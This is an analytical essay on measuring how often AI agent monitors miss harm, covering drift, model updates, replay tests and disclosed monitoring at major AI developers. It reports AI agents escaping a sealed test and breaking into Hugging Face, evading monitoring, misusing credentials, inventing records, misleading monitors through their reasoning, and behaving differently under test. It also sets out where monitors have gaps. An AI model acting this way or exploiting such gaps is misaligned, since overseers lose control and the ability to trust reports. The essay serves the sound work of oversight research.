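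The test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so when the rate changes, a long good record can delay detection. Suppose the company's monitor misses 1% of harmful cases, then suddenly starts missing 10%, and the company wants an alarm at 5%. If the change comes after three months, the average passes 5% within two and a half months. If the change comes after two years, the average takes 19 months to pass 5%.

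One remedy, described by Podkopaev and Ramdas, is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. With so many tests running, false alarms will happen eventually. If each test has a chance δ of ever giving a false alarm, the average wait for one is at least 1/δ cases. The company has 1,200 harmful cases a year, so to have at most about one false alarm a year, it needs δ to be 1 in 1,200. In the earlier betting game, the bettor would then have to turn one dollar into 1,200 dollars instead of 20.

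The delay then depends on how much worse the monitor has become. The table gives approximate average delays for bets well suited to the new miss rate, assuming staff know the right answer for every harmful case.

| Miss rate rises from 1% to | Harmful cases before the alarm | Months at 100 a month | Misses in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 5% | 172 | 1.7 | 9 |
| 3% | 539 | 5.4 | 16 |
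| 2% | 1,811 | 18 | 36 |

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a related method, whose expected delay also shrinks as the change becomes more harmful. A collapse triggers an alarm within weeks, but a doubled miss rate can go undetected for a year and a half. The absence of an alarm is therefore evidence only against drift large enough for the test to have detected by now. If audits establish the right answer for only a tenth of the harmful cases, every delay in the table is ten times as long.

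Unlabelled cases can shorten the delay a little. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use prediction-powered inference for this, with a second model's answers for the unlabelled cases. They had one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step:

| Test | Average error passes the limit | Alarm with labelled cases only | Alarm with unlabelled cases added |
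|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, growing noise | step 600 | about step 800 | about step 760 |
| Language model, harder questions | step 280 | about step 530 | about step 500 |

The alarms came 160 to 250 labelled cases late, even though Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. A stricter limit would have made them later. A better second model shortened the delay. For the language model, the alarm came at about step 509 on average with the weakest of five second models, and at about step 450 with the strongest.

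An alarm gives the owner reason to stop relying on the old record, but the owner still has to find a repair that works. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, the system accepted updates only after they passed an audit, yet the accepted updates improved the catch rate on fresh cases in just 44 of 79 repairs.

### Estimating accuracy without right answers

Many monitors give each case a score that is supposed to be the probability of harm. If the scores are calibrated, so that a score of 0.2 means harm 20% of the time, the owner can estimate the catch rate without opening a single session:

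estimated catch rate = sum of scores of flagged cases / sum of scores of all cases

Suppose the company's 1,000 flagged sessions have an average score of 0.09 and the 999,000 others have an average of 0.00001. The scores add up to 90 for the flagged sessions and about 10 for the others, which gives an estimated catch rate of 90%. But if the true average among the unflagged sessions is 0.0001, they contain about 100 misses, and the catch rate is 47%. The company would need the large audits that this method was supposed to replace to tell these two averages apart.

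Drift makes the problem worse because it can change the right answers without changing the monitor's scores. If 50 sessions of a new kind of sabotage appear and the monitor scores them all near zero, the estimated catch rate stays at 90% while the true rate falls to 60%. Vardal and colleagues note that models can become less accurate on new data while remaining just as confident.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tested safety classifiers that read embeddings, the lists of numbers another model uses to represent text. It simulated the small shifts in these numbers that an update to the other model might cause. Once the shift reached 1% to 2%, the classifiers failed abruptly, and their confidence scores no longer indicated whether they were right.

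Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a test that uses no labels. That test never raised an alarm in the image experiment, although the average error passed the limit at step 600. They explain that such tests can guarantee a low false alarm rate only by making hard-to-check assumptions about the deployed model's calibration, and an owner needs recent correct labels to check them.

Vardal and colleagues take another approach for a car's road-sign classifier. They add haze and blur to images of signs, measure the classifier's accuracy at each level of damage, and train a monitor to recognise the level from the image alone. In their example, the car drives normally if the expected accuracy is above 70%, limits its speed between 40% and 70%, and hands over control or stops below 40%. The monitor doesn't need to know the correct answers on the road, because its developers measured the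 effect of each kind of damage beforehand. The estimate holds only for the kinds of damage they simulated, so it would not reveal that a country had redesigned its signs.

For the company's monitor, signals that need no labels are most useful for deciding where staff should look. If the scores for one customer's sessions suddenly change, staff can review a random sample of that customer's unflagged sessions the same week, rather than wait for the monthly audit to include a few of them.

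## When the monitor or the system it watches is updated

Drift often builds up over months, but an update can make old evidence out of date in a day. *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, warns that miles driven before an update to the software or its decision model "may no longer indicate safety quality". Owners expect to retest a monitor after retraining it, but they can more easily overlook that an update to the monitored system can change the miss rate of an unchanged monitor.

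### A catch rate belongs to a pair

A monitor's miss rate depends on the mix of harms it has to detect, and the system it watches determines that mix. A measured miss rate therefore applies only to that monitor paired with the version of the system it was measured on.

In an earlier example, the company's agents caused 94 file deletions, five password thefts and one act of backup sabotage a month, and the monitor missed 1%, 2% and 30% of them. Suppose a new version of the agents causes only a tenth as many deletions and thefts. The result depends on what happens to sabotage:

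| Version of the agents | Harmful sessions a month | Miss rate | Missed sessions a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 1.3% | 1.3 |
| New, still one act of sabotage | 11 | 3.7% | 0.4 |
| New, five acts of sabotage | 15 | 11% | 1.6 |

In the second row, the monitor's miss rate nearly triples, but customers are better off because fewer harmful sessions get past it. In the third row, the agents do 85% less harm, but more harm goes undetected. This can happen only if the update makes some kind of harm more common or harder to detect.

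Popov and Strigini's *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (2010) argued that a main program with a checker is as difficult to assess as several programs doing the same job in parallel, and that the difficulties are subtler. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) measures the monitor and the system together. Its "safety gain" compares the system's safety with and without the monitor, and its "residual hazard" compares the monitored system with an ideal one. For the company, the last column of the table is the residual hazard.

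### A better driver in a less safe car

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in simulated driving. They trained a neural network by trial and error to drive a car and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, was a conventional program, not a learned one. It used a laser scanner to track objects ahead and braked when the car came too close to one for its speed.

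They chose 150 routes and combined each with four levels of traffic and four random seeds, which gave 2,400 scenarios. The default traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each of the five controllers drove every scenario without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues then measured the monitor's catch rate with the replay method described earlier. With twice the usual number of vehicles, they found:

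| Training stage | Crashes per km, controller alone | Catch rate | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the controller's own crash rate fell by 26%, from 0.69 to 0.51 per kilometre. But the monitor's catch rate fell from 75% to 60%, and the whole car crashed 18% more often. The monitor would have had to catch 66% of the stage 5 controller's crashes to keep the car as safe as it was at stage 2. Terrosi and colleagues explain that the controller had learned to handle many situations in which it used to need the monitor, and the monitor coped less well with those that remained. Removing situations the monitor handled well could not by itself have made the car crash more, so the stage 5 controller must also have caused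 more crashes of the kind that the monitor couldn't prevent.

A developer who assumed that the catch rate measured at stage 2 still held at stage 5 would have expected 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels. The true figure was 0.174, so the estimate would have been 39% too low.

The fall in the catch rate is better established than the rise in crashes. Each controller drove 600 scenarios at each traffic level. Even if every scenario had ended in a crash without the monitor, the 18% rise in crashes would be only about 1.6 times its standard error. But the car crashed more often at stage 5 than at stage 2 at all four traffic levels, and the average rise of 13% is about 2.4 times its standard error. On the same assumption, the drop in catch rate from 0.75 to 0.60 is more than five times its standard error. The car was safer at stage 2 than at stage 5, but less safe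 at every other earlier stage, so most of the possible updates to stage 5 would have made the car safer, even though the catch rate fell.

Terrosi and colleagues don't expect their numbers to apply to real vehicles. Without the monitor, their car crashed every one to three kilometres, which let them count many crashes but makes it unlike anything on the road. They trained the controller only once, and their set-up did not allow the monitor to cause crashes by braking unnecessarily. The experiment shows that such surprises can happen, so a safety argument can't assume that they won't, but they say it doesn't show how common they are in practice. They conclude that developers need to assess the controller and the monitor together after every change to the learned part, which is much more work than assessing each separately.

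### Models that become easier to monitor

No direct replication seems to have appeared, but researchers have studied a similar question in language models. Many of these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports on extra training designed to make this reasoning more revealing. Two monitors read the beginning of the reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be safe. After the training, both predicted more accurately on all three benchmarks. Unsafe answers became less common on two benchmarks and stayed about as common on the third.

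Here the monitors became more accurate as the monitored system improved, the opposite of what happened with the simulated car, but the developers had trained for that result. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check does not always make models easier to monitor, and that the effect depends strongly on the training data. An owner therefore can't predict whether a monitor will become more or less accurate just from knowing that the new model is more capable.

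Developers can also weaken a monitor without training against it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers a developer who saves several versions of a model during training and picks one partly by how rarely it triggers the monitor. The chosen version might be the one that hides its bad behaviour best. The paper expects this effect to be minor in practice and smaller than the safety benefits, but does not measure it. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether training a controller on the monitor's alerts would reduce the catch rate further.

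### A new version every two months

Suppose the company releases a new version of its agent monitor every two months. At 100 harmful sessions a month, each version monitors at most 200 before the next one replaces it. If a version catches all 200, its own record can only establish a miss rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. A single miss raises that bound to about 2.35%. Even with no misses, the company reaches the 1.5% bound only on the day it retires the version. Halfway through the two months, the bound is still about 3%.

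Updates to the agents shorten the record further. If the company replaces the monitor every two months and the agents every three, it runs four pairings of monitor and agents every six months, and two of them last only one month. It could update both on the same day to get longer stable periods, but if the catch rate then fell, staff would find it harder to tell which update was responsible.

To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1% using only the record of one pair of monitor and agent versions, the company would have to leave both unchanged for three months. A claim of 0.1% would require two and a half years. Few companies would go that long without an update, particularly when new kinds of harm appear and the monitor needs to learn to recognise them. The alternative is to carry over some evidence from earlier versions.

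### "Not worse than the existing system"

The IEC 61508 standard accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, say that one could reasonably object that this is too harsh. They accept that a small change can drastically reduce reliability but consider this rare, so the old record should still count as some evidence.

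One way to count it is to argue that the new system is not worse than the existing one. Regulators already use versions of this argument. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires changes to leave safety at least as good as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, put the argument in mathematical form. If A is the failure probability of the old system and B that of the new one, the assessor states a confidence φ that B is no greater than A:

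P(B ≤ A) = φ

Even if an assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one, reusing the old system's prior may not be cautious. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the old monitor misses 0.01% of harmful cases and a 10% chance that it misses 10%, and applies the same figures to the new monitor. If the new monitor then caught 100 harmful cases in a row, the assessor would be almost certain that it misses less than 1%, because a monitor that misses 10% would hardly ever do that.

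But the update may have turned a monitor that missed 10% into one that misses slightly over 1%. A partly repaired monitor like this can be harder to expose than the one it replaced, because it still has about a 37% chance of catching 100 in a row. If the assessor allows for this possibility, confidence in the 1% claim is only 96%. Littlewood and colleagues warn that reusing the old prior is optimistic for this reason.

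### How far the old record can raise confidence

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* combines the "not worse" argument with conservative Bayesian inference. Its example is a self-driving car whose software stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 driving scenarios. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter.

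After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the paper gives a confidence of 0.844 that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 0.899, where it levels off because more winter driving can't remove the assessor's doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter. The 1,000 old winter scenarios therefore add about as much confidence as 120 new summer ones would.

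These figures seem to depend on a stronger premise than the one the paper states. The beliefs below fit every condition in the example:

| Prior probability | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | slightly over 1 in 1,000 | the same as in winter |
| 10% | 0 | slightly over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 (always fails) | 1 in 10,000 |

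With these beliefs, confidence is 0.827 without the winter record and 0.847 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios, so the paper's figures can't be the guaranteed minimum for its stated conditions. Confidence also peaks at about 0.86 and falls below 0.30 after 30,000 clean winter scenarios, instead of leveling off. The longer the car drives without a failure in winter, the more likely it is that the car never fails in winter, and in this table a car that never fails in winter is too unreliable in summer. The paper omits its proof, so its calculation may use an unstated assumption.

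Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, had found the same rise and fall and proposed a stronger premise that prevents it. They call it unconditional improvement: whatever the old failure probability really was, there is a probability φ that the new one is no higher. The table violates this premise, because if the car never fails in winter, it is certain to be worse in summer. Under unconditional improvement, more clean operation of the old system raises confidence towards a limit:

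φ(1 − ε)^n / (φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n)

Here n is the number of clean cases with the new system, p is the bound in the claim, and ε is the stricter engineering goal. For the car, the limit is 0.915. With no new cases, the limit is φ, so the assessor can't be more confident in the new system than in the change itself, however long the old record is.

The assessor would reach the same limit with no old record but with prior confidence φ that the new system meets its goal, so the company's table of prior confidence also applies to updates. At the assessor's earlier prior confidence of 72%, each new version needs about 200 clean cases to support the 1% claim, which is as many as it will ever encounter. If the assessor is 90% confident in unconditional improvement and the old record is long enough, the new version needs only about 76 clean cases, which takes a little over three weeks.

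### What would justify the premise for a retrained model

Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence for an improvement claim. The strongest for a monitor is a design in which the new system can fail only where the old one also failed. The company could do this by running the old monitor beside the new one and raising an alarm whenever either of them does. As long as the agents stay the same, the pair should catch everything the old monitor would have caught. The drawback is more false alarms, with up to 2,000 flagged sessions a month instead of 1,000 if the two monitors never agree. Some doubt remains because added safety equipment occasionally makes a system less safe, for example if the second monitor delays the first.

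Fixing known faults is weaker evidence of reliability. In conventional software, an engineer can often change one part without changing the rest, though Salako and colleagues note that fixes sometimes introduce new faults. Retraining a model to catch a new kind of sabotage adjusts parameters that the model also uses to recognise password theft, so the company can't assume that its performance on theft is unaffected.

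A better development process is even weaker evidence that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one. A version trained with more data and a better method will usually be better than a product of the old method. But the old version may have been an unusually good product of a poor method, and a long clean record makes that more likely. A better process therefore supports only the plain "not worse" premise, under which more evidence from the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one.

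Past updates can help the owner estimate φ. If the company's last ten updates all left the catch rate at least as good as before, and every possible success rate was equally likely to begin with, there is an 11 in 12 chance that the next update will too. But ten successes only show with 95% confidence that the success rate is above 74%. At one update every two months, ten updates take 20 months, and the company would have to measure the catch rate well enough each time to know that it hadn't fallen. Little more than half of the audited repairs in *Regime-Conditional Verification* helped on fresh cases, which is a reason not to assume that φ is high.

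When the company updates its agents, the premise has to cover the agents and the monitor together. Even if the new agents cause less harm, the monitor may catch a smaller share of it, and the amount that goes undetected may not fall. Terrosi and colleagues' car is an example of both. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues add that developers may change a vehicle to improve its performance, which is no reason to expect it to be safer. The framework in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* keeps the system fixed and leaves software updates to future work, so it doesn't yet cover updates to the company's agents.

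### Replaying stored cases

When only the monitor has changed, the company can run the new version on every harmful session in its archive to check whether it still catches what the old version caught. This takes hours instead of months. If the new version misses 30 archived password thefts that the old one flagged, the company has good reason not to release it.

A good result is harder to interpret, because the old monitor largely determined what went into the archive. Suppose that after a year the archive holds 1,080 harmful sessions that the old version flagged and 20 that it missed but audits or customers revealed. The old version scores 98% on this archive, even if it actually missed a third of all harmful sessions that year. A new version with the same blind spots would score just as well.

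A better version could even score worse on the archive than the old one. Suppose it catches 1,060 of the 1,080 harmful sessions the old version caught and 15 of the 20 it is known to have missed, for a total of 1,075. If the year had 1,600 harmful sessions, the old version caught 68% of them. The new version would catch about 91% if the 20 known misses are typical of all the sessions the old version missed. Staff should therefore report results for the two parts of the archive separately, although a result based on 20 misses is very uncertain.

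Some recordings also end early because the old monitor stopped the agent. If it stopped an agent at the fortieth command, a new version that would have raised the alarm at the forty-second will appear to have missed the session. Staff can check such cases by letting the agent continue in a sealed copy of the system.

Replay can't show how a new version of the agents behaves, because the recordings contain only what the old version did. If only the agents have changed, running the same monitor on the same recordings will normally reproduce the old verdicts. If Terrosi and colleagues had replayed only the stage 2 controller's runs, they would have measured the same 75% catch rate with doubled vehicles no matter how much the controller changed afterwards. They found the drop because they had each controller drive all the scenarios and then replayed that controller's runs.

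The company can do something similar by storing the starting conditions of old tasks, giving those tasks to the new agents in a sealed environment, and running the monitor on the resulting sessions. But harm is rare. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, the company would need to run about three million tasks to see 299 harmful sessions, which is as many tasks as its customers give the agents in three months. It could rerun only the tasks that led to harm before, which would show whether the new agents still cause the same harm. However, this would miss any harm the new agents cause in tasks that used to be safe, and a new kind of harm could lower the catch rate most.

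If the agents stay the same for long enough, the company can get more evidence from live use by overlapping monitor versions. Each new monitor runs silently for two months alongside the current one, then replaces it for two months. The new monitor will have been tested on up to 200 harmful cases when it takes over and up to 400 by the time it is replaced. If it misses none of 400 cases, that supports an upper bound of about 0.75% on its miss rate. The sessions that the current monitor stops will still end early, so staff have to continue some of them in a sealed copy.

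## What the records of AI agent monitors support so far

The company in the running example knows how many sessions its monitor reads and how many its staff have audited. Outsiders know far less about the agent monitors that AI developers run over their own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published descriptions of how their monitors work, but these give few of the numbers needed to judge how often the monitors miss something.

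### What the three companies have disclosed

The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI (2026) compared what the three companies had disclosed by 30 October 2026, the day after OpenAI published its account of its monitoring system. The table combines that comparison with the site's article on OpenAI, *OpenAI* (2026). A dash means neither article gives a figure.

| Developer | Activity examined | Monitored share | Overall catch rate | Delay before a person looks |
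|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | — | all training, tests and tool use for its most capable models, most activity for the next tier | absent from its October post | usually under 15 minutes for the most urgent alerts, where paging is on |
| Anthropic | — | most high-risk internal use, no percentage published; 0.2% of some traffic | — | days |
| Google DeepMind | about 1 million tasks | — | — | — |

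Neither article gives a total number of harmful cases or misses for any of the three, so an outsider can't calculate a miss rate from them.

Google DeepMind comes closest to giving a volume. A prototype monitor reviewed about a million tasks that coding agents had carried out inside the company. According to DeepMind, most of the events it flagged came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal and not from hostile intent. Suppose, more favourably, that the monitor had found no hostile task at all. The highest plausible rate of hostile tasks, with 95% confidence, would then be about

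3 / (number of tasks × catch rate)

The bound is three in a million if the monitor catches every hostile task, but 30 in a million if it catches only one in ten. The million tasks are therefore evidence of how rare hostile behaviour is only if the catch rate is already known.

The agent's intent is also the wrong test for a monitor. An agent that deletes a customer's files because it misread an instruction has still done harm, and the monitor was right to flag it. If DeepMind's reviewers counted such flags as false alarms, they would understate both the harm and the number of catches. The company's June 2026 roadmap proposes better measures: coverage (the monitored share), ability to detect (the catch rate) and response time (the delay before someone acts).

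### How much of the activity the monitors read

In July 2026, agents built on an internal OpenAI research model escaped from the sealed environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring. They estimated that 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

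Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic that the monitor should have covered may have gone unreviewed between May and July. Eligible traffic made up 75% to 94% of the total. If all of it came from Codex and 10% was missed, the monitor reviewed between 68% and 85% of total traffic. The share could be higher if some eligible traffic came from elsewhere.

The share of all harm that a monitor catches is its monitored share multiplied by its catch rate, as long as harm is equally common in the traffic it doesn't read. For the example company, with 100 harmful sessions a month, that gives:

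| Monitored share | Undetected harmful sessions, 1% miss rate | Undetected harmful sessions, 10% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 85% | 16 | 24 |
| 68% | 33 | 39 |
| 0.2% | 99.8 | 99.8 |

When a monitor reads 68% of the traffic, cutting its miss rate from 10% to 1% would catch about six more harmful sessions a month. Leaving the miss rate at 10% and reading all the traffic would catch 29 more.

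Harm may be more common in some traffic than in other traffic, though. The Hugging Face incident began in tests that OpenAI ran without monitors for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents all happened in the part of its traffic that it sampled at 0.2%, as the personal blog ai.rud.is (2026) points out. Perhaps both companies monitored their agents least closely where the agents had the most freedom. Or perhaps monitors elsewhere stopped similar behaviour before it became an incident worth reporting. The published figures fit both explanations, so we can't reliably infer how much of the harm a monitor reads from how much of the traffic it reads.

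Owners can also be wrong about what they monitor. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these were missing from about 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anyone who assumed the classifiers were running would have wrongly counted those exchanges as part of their operating history. These classifiers detect misuse by people, not misbehaviour by agents, but the same mistake would make an agent monitor's record unreliable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that OpenAI's agent monitoring was also sometimes off or incomplete.

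Both companies have since widened their coverage. Anthropic has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, claims that the company now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. Full coverage would remove the largest known gap, but it would not provide records for the period before the expansion. METR and Redwood assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, so the wider system had at most four months of history when OpenAI made that claim.

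### What a 0.2% sample can find

If the example company sampled its traffic at Anthropic's lowest rate, its monitor would read 2,000 of the million sessions each month. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the 100 harmful sessions is

1 − 0.998^100 = 18%

The monitor would receive one harmful session every five months on average. At that rate, it would take about 125 years to receive the 299 needed to support a 1% claim.

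A sample with no harmful sessions is also weak evidence about the rest of the traffic. Even if the monitor never misses, 2,000 harmless sessions only rule out a harmful share above about 0.15%. The month could still contain about 1,500 harmful sessions, 15 times the true number.

Sampling works better when one fault affects many sessions. If a faulty tool caused 1,500 harmful sessions in a month, the sample would include at least one of them 95% of the time, and staff could then trace the fault. If a single agent broke into an outside system once, the chance that the sample included that session would be one in 500. The company would have to read about 3% of its sessions for a 95% chance of including at least one of its 100 harmful ones, and on average it would still not read 97 of the harmful sessions.

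Anthropic might sample individual exchanges or whole sessions, and the choice would affect these figures. If it sampled exchanges, a long harmful session would have more chances to appear in the sample, but the monitor might receive only a harmless-looking fragment of it.

### Four layers and a random check

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes an OpenAI system that passes suspicious activity through up to four layers. Small classifiers first look for worrying patterns in the numbers inside the model as it works. A language model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If that language model flags something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records to determine whether to alert a person.

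The layers in a nuclear plant are different, because any one of them can act when the others fail. In OpenAI's system, a harmful case generally has to get through every layer to reach a person, so each added layer removes false alarms but creates another chance to drop a real case. Suppose four layers catch 95%, 90%, 90% and 95% of the harmful cases that reach them. Together they catch

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 73%

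OpenAI audits the first layer, which consists of small classifiers, by sending a random 5% of the activity they clear to the next layer. It does this because it is still assessing whether the classifiers can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Estimating how many cases they miss requires this kind of random check.

If the example company rechecked 5% of its 999,000 unflagged sessions and found no harm, it could be 95% confident that the monitor had missed fewer than 59 harmful sessions. With 90 confirmed catches, the monitor's catch rate would then be at least 61%. From the audit of 10,000 sessions in an earlier example, the company could conclude only that the catch rate was at least 23%.

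For OpenAI, the check is weaker than this calculation suggests, because the auditor is another model and may overlook the same harm. The check also doesn't cover training runs for the most advanced models or internal Codex traffic, which skip the small classifiers and go straight to the second layer. Neither Diario TI nor NDTV Profit describes a random check on what the second layer passes, so their accounts can't be used to estimate how often that layer misses harm in the work where OpenAI considers the monitoring most sensitive.

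### What tests of the monitors add

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts. Monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more harmful cases than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna. But OpenAI acknowledges that it optimised the monitor's instructions for Sol, which accounts for part of the difference. The ranking may help OpenAI choose a model for its monitor, but without the detection rates, nobody outside the company can tell whether the best monitor misses 2% or 40% of harmful cases.

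METR reviewed an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 model and found that the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's chain of thought, and about 50% when it couldn't. Diario TI interprets this as a sign that reasoning that justifies an action can mislead the monitor. A claim about a monitor's reliability therefore has to specify what information the monitor receives. An owner who adds the chain of thought to improve a monitor can't assume that its earlier record still applies.

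Both percentages are catch rates for single actions, not whole sessions. If the monitor judged each action independently, a 1% chance per action would give it a 63% chance of flagging at least one action in a session of 100. A 50% chance per action would give it a 97% chance in a session of five. The judgments are probably not independent, though, because the same justification may accompany every action in the session. All the actions also come from one incident, so they count as a single case for predicting the next incident.

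A monitored model may also behave differently when it can recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to reasoning about what a test is for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Testing a monitor on such models could therefore expose it to a different mix of misbehaviour from the one it will face in use.

OpenAI also has auditing agents that search for misbehaviour by changing a model's task and environment and watching how it responds. They have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records, for example. This behaviour may test a monitor more realistically than sessions that staff write, because the model itself produces it. But it can't show how often models misbehave in ordinary work, because the auditing agents go looking for misbehaviour.

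### Two incidents caught out of two

OpenAI's October post gives two examples of its monitors succeeding. In September, a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through its current monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

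If both count as catches, the lower bound on the catch rate follows from the formula for a clean record. A monitor with catch rate c catches two incidents out of two with probability c². Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

c = √0.05 = 22%

The two successes are therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with a monitor that misses almost 80% of incidents. The monitor would have to catch 29 separate incidents without a miss to show, at the same confidence, that it catches more than 90%.

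Only the September incident was a live test, though. The monitors weren't running in the tests where the Hugging Face incident began, so any claim that they would have caught it relies on a reconstruction. One live catch out of one gives a lower bound of 5% on the catch rate.

Even that bound ignores verification bias, since incidents that the monitors miss are less likely to appear in any published list.

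The count also depends on what qualifies as an alarm. Help Net Security describes two other cases of misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents. Neither received the highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and the system didn't automatically stop either run. If an alarm has to reach a person at once to count as a catch, the record might be two out of four, which would reduce the lower bound to about 10%. If a log entry is enough, these cases could count as catches. An owner has to define an alarm before counting, because otherwise it is easy to choose the definition that makes the record look better.

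### Why the Hugging Face replay is weak evidence

OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to the Hugging Face incident. By the time it replayed the incident, its engineers knew what the agents had done and what the old system had not monitored. A system that had learned only from this incident would pass the replay, so a pass does not establish that the new system can recognise unfamiliar kinds of attack.

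Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the expanded system catches 90% of new incidents or 30%. If it catches one new incident in live use, the probability that it is the better system rises from 50% to 75%. Now suppose it catches the old incident in a replay instead. The better system would certainly have passed, but the worse one had perhaps a 95% chance of passing too, because its designers knew what it had to catch. The probability that it is the better system rises only to

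0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 51%

The 95% is an assumption, but any figure close to 100% gives nearly the same answer. The assumption holds if OpenAI built the monitors with the incident in mind, even if it didn't adjust them until they passed.

Redwood Research received about 1,300 agent transcripts from the incident, mostly from 7 to 13 July, for its own investigation with METR. The transcripts can show in detail how the agents behaved, but they count as only one case as evidence about the next incident, because the agents were built on the same model and took part in the same operation.

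The next incident may also look quite different. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring across the whole course of a task. *How we measure alignment*, also from OpenAI, accepts that evidence from one generation of models may not be enough for the next. It says that some advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. Later agents may use that ability in ways that replaying the records of earlier agents can't show.

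A replay of one harmful incident also doesn't measure false alarms. A system that alerted staff to every session would have passed the same test, perhaps with an earlier alert.

The replay is still worth running, because missing an attack that OpenAI had studied for weeks would have been strong evidence of a serious weakness in the new monitors. They caught it, so OpenAI has probably closed a known gap. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of the result, and Redwood's investigation did not set out to confirm OpenAI's account of the incident.

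The September incident is better evidence because it happened after the expansion began and the monitors had to respond to it live. But it took place in a training run, where OpenAI's monitoring is strongest, so one detection there supports few conclusions about monitoring agents that do everyday work for employees.

### From an alarm to a person who acts

The replay's 30-hour lead would have helped only if somebody had acted on the alert in time. OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access, as early as late May, and that some early signs should have triggered a faster response.

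False alarms limit how often OpenAI can ask people to respond. Diario TI reports that only alerts about training of the most advanced models can page someone at any hour. Most other alerts page people only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. A 40-hour week covers 24% of all hours, so if the alerts limited to working hours arrived at random times, about three quarters of them would come when nobody would be paged.

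The Hugging Face incident began in a test, not a training run. If a similar test set off an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday, nobody might review it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later and twice the lead found in the replay. Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically, which would avoid the wait. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

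Even when paging works, the time between checks adds to the delay. For training runs and Codex, OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. If the most urgent alerts take up to 15 minutes to reach someone, an agent could act for up to 45 minutes before a person heard about it. That may be soon enough to stop a slow attack but not the deletion of a database, which can take seconds. For harm this fast, a catch rate should count only alarms that come before the damage.

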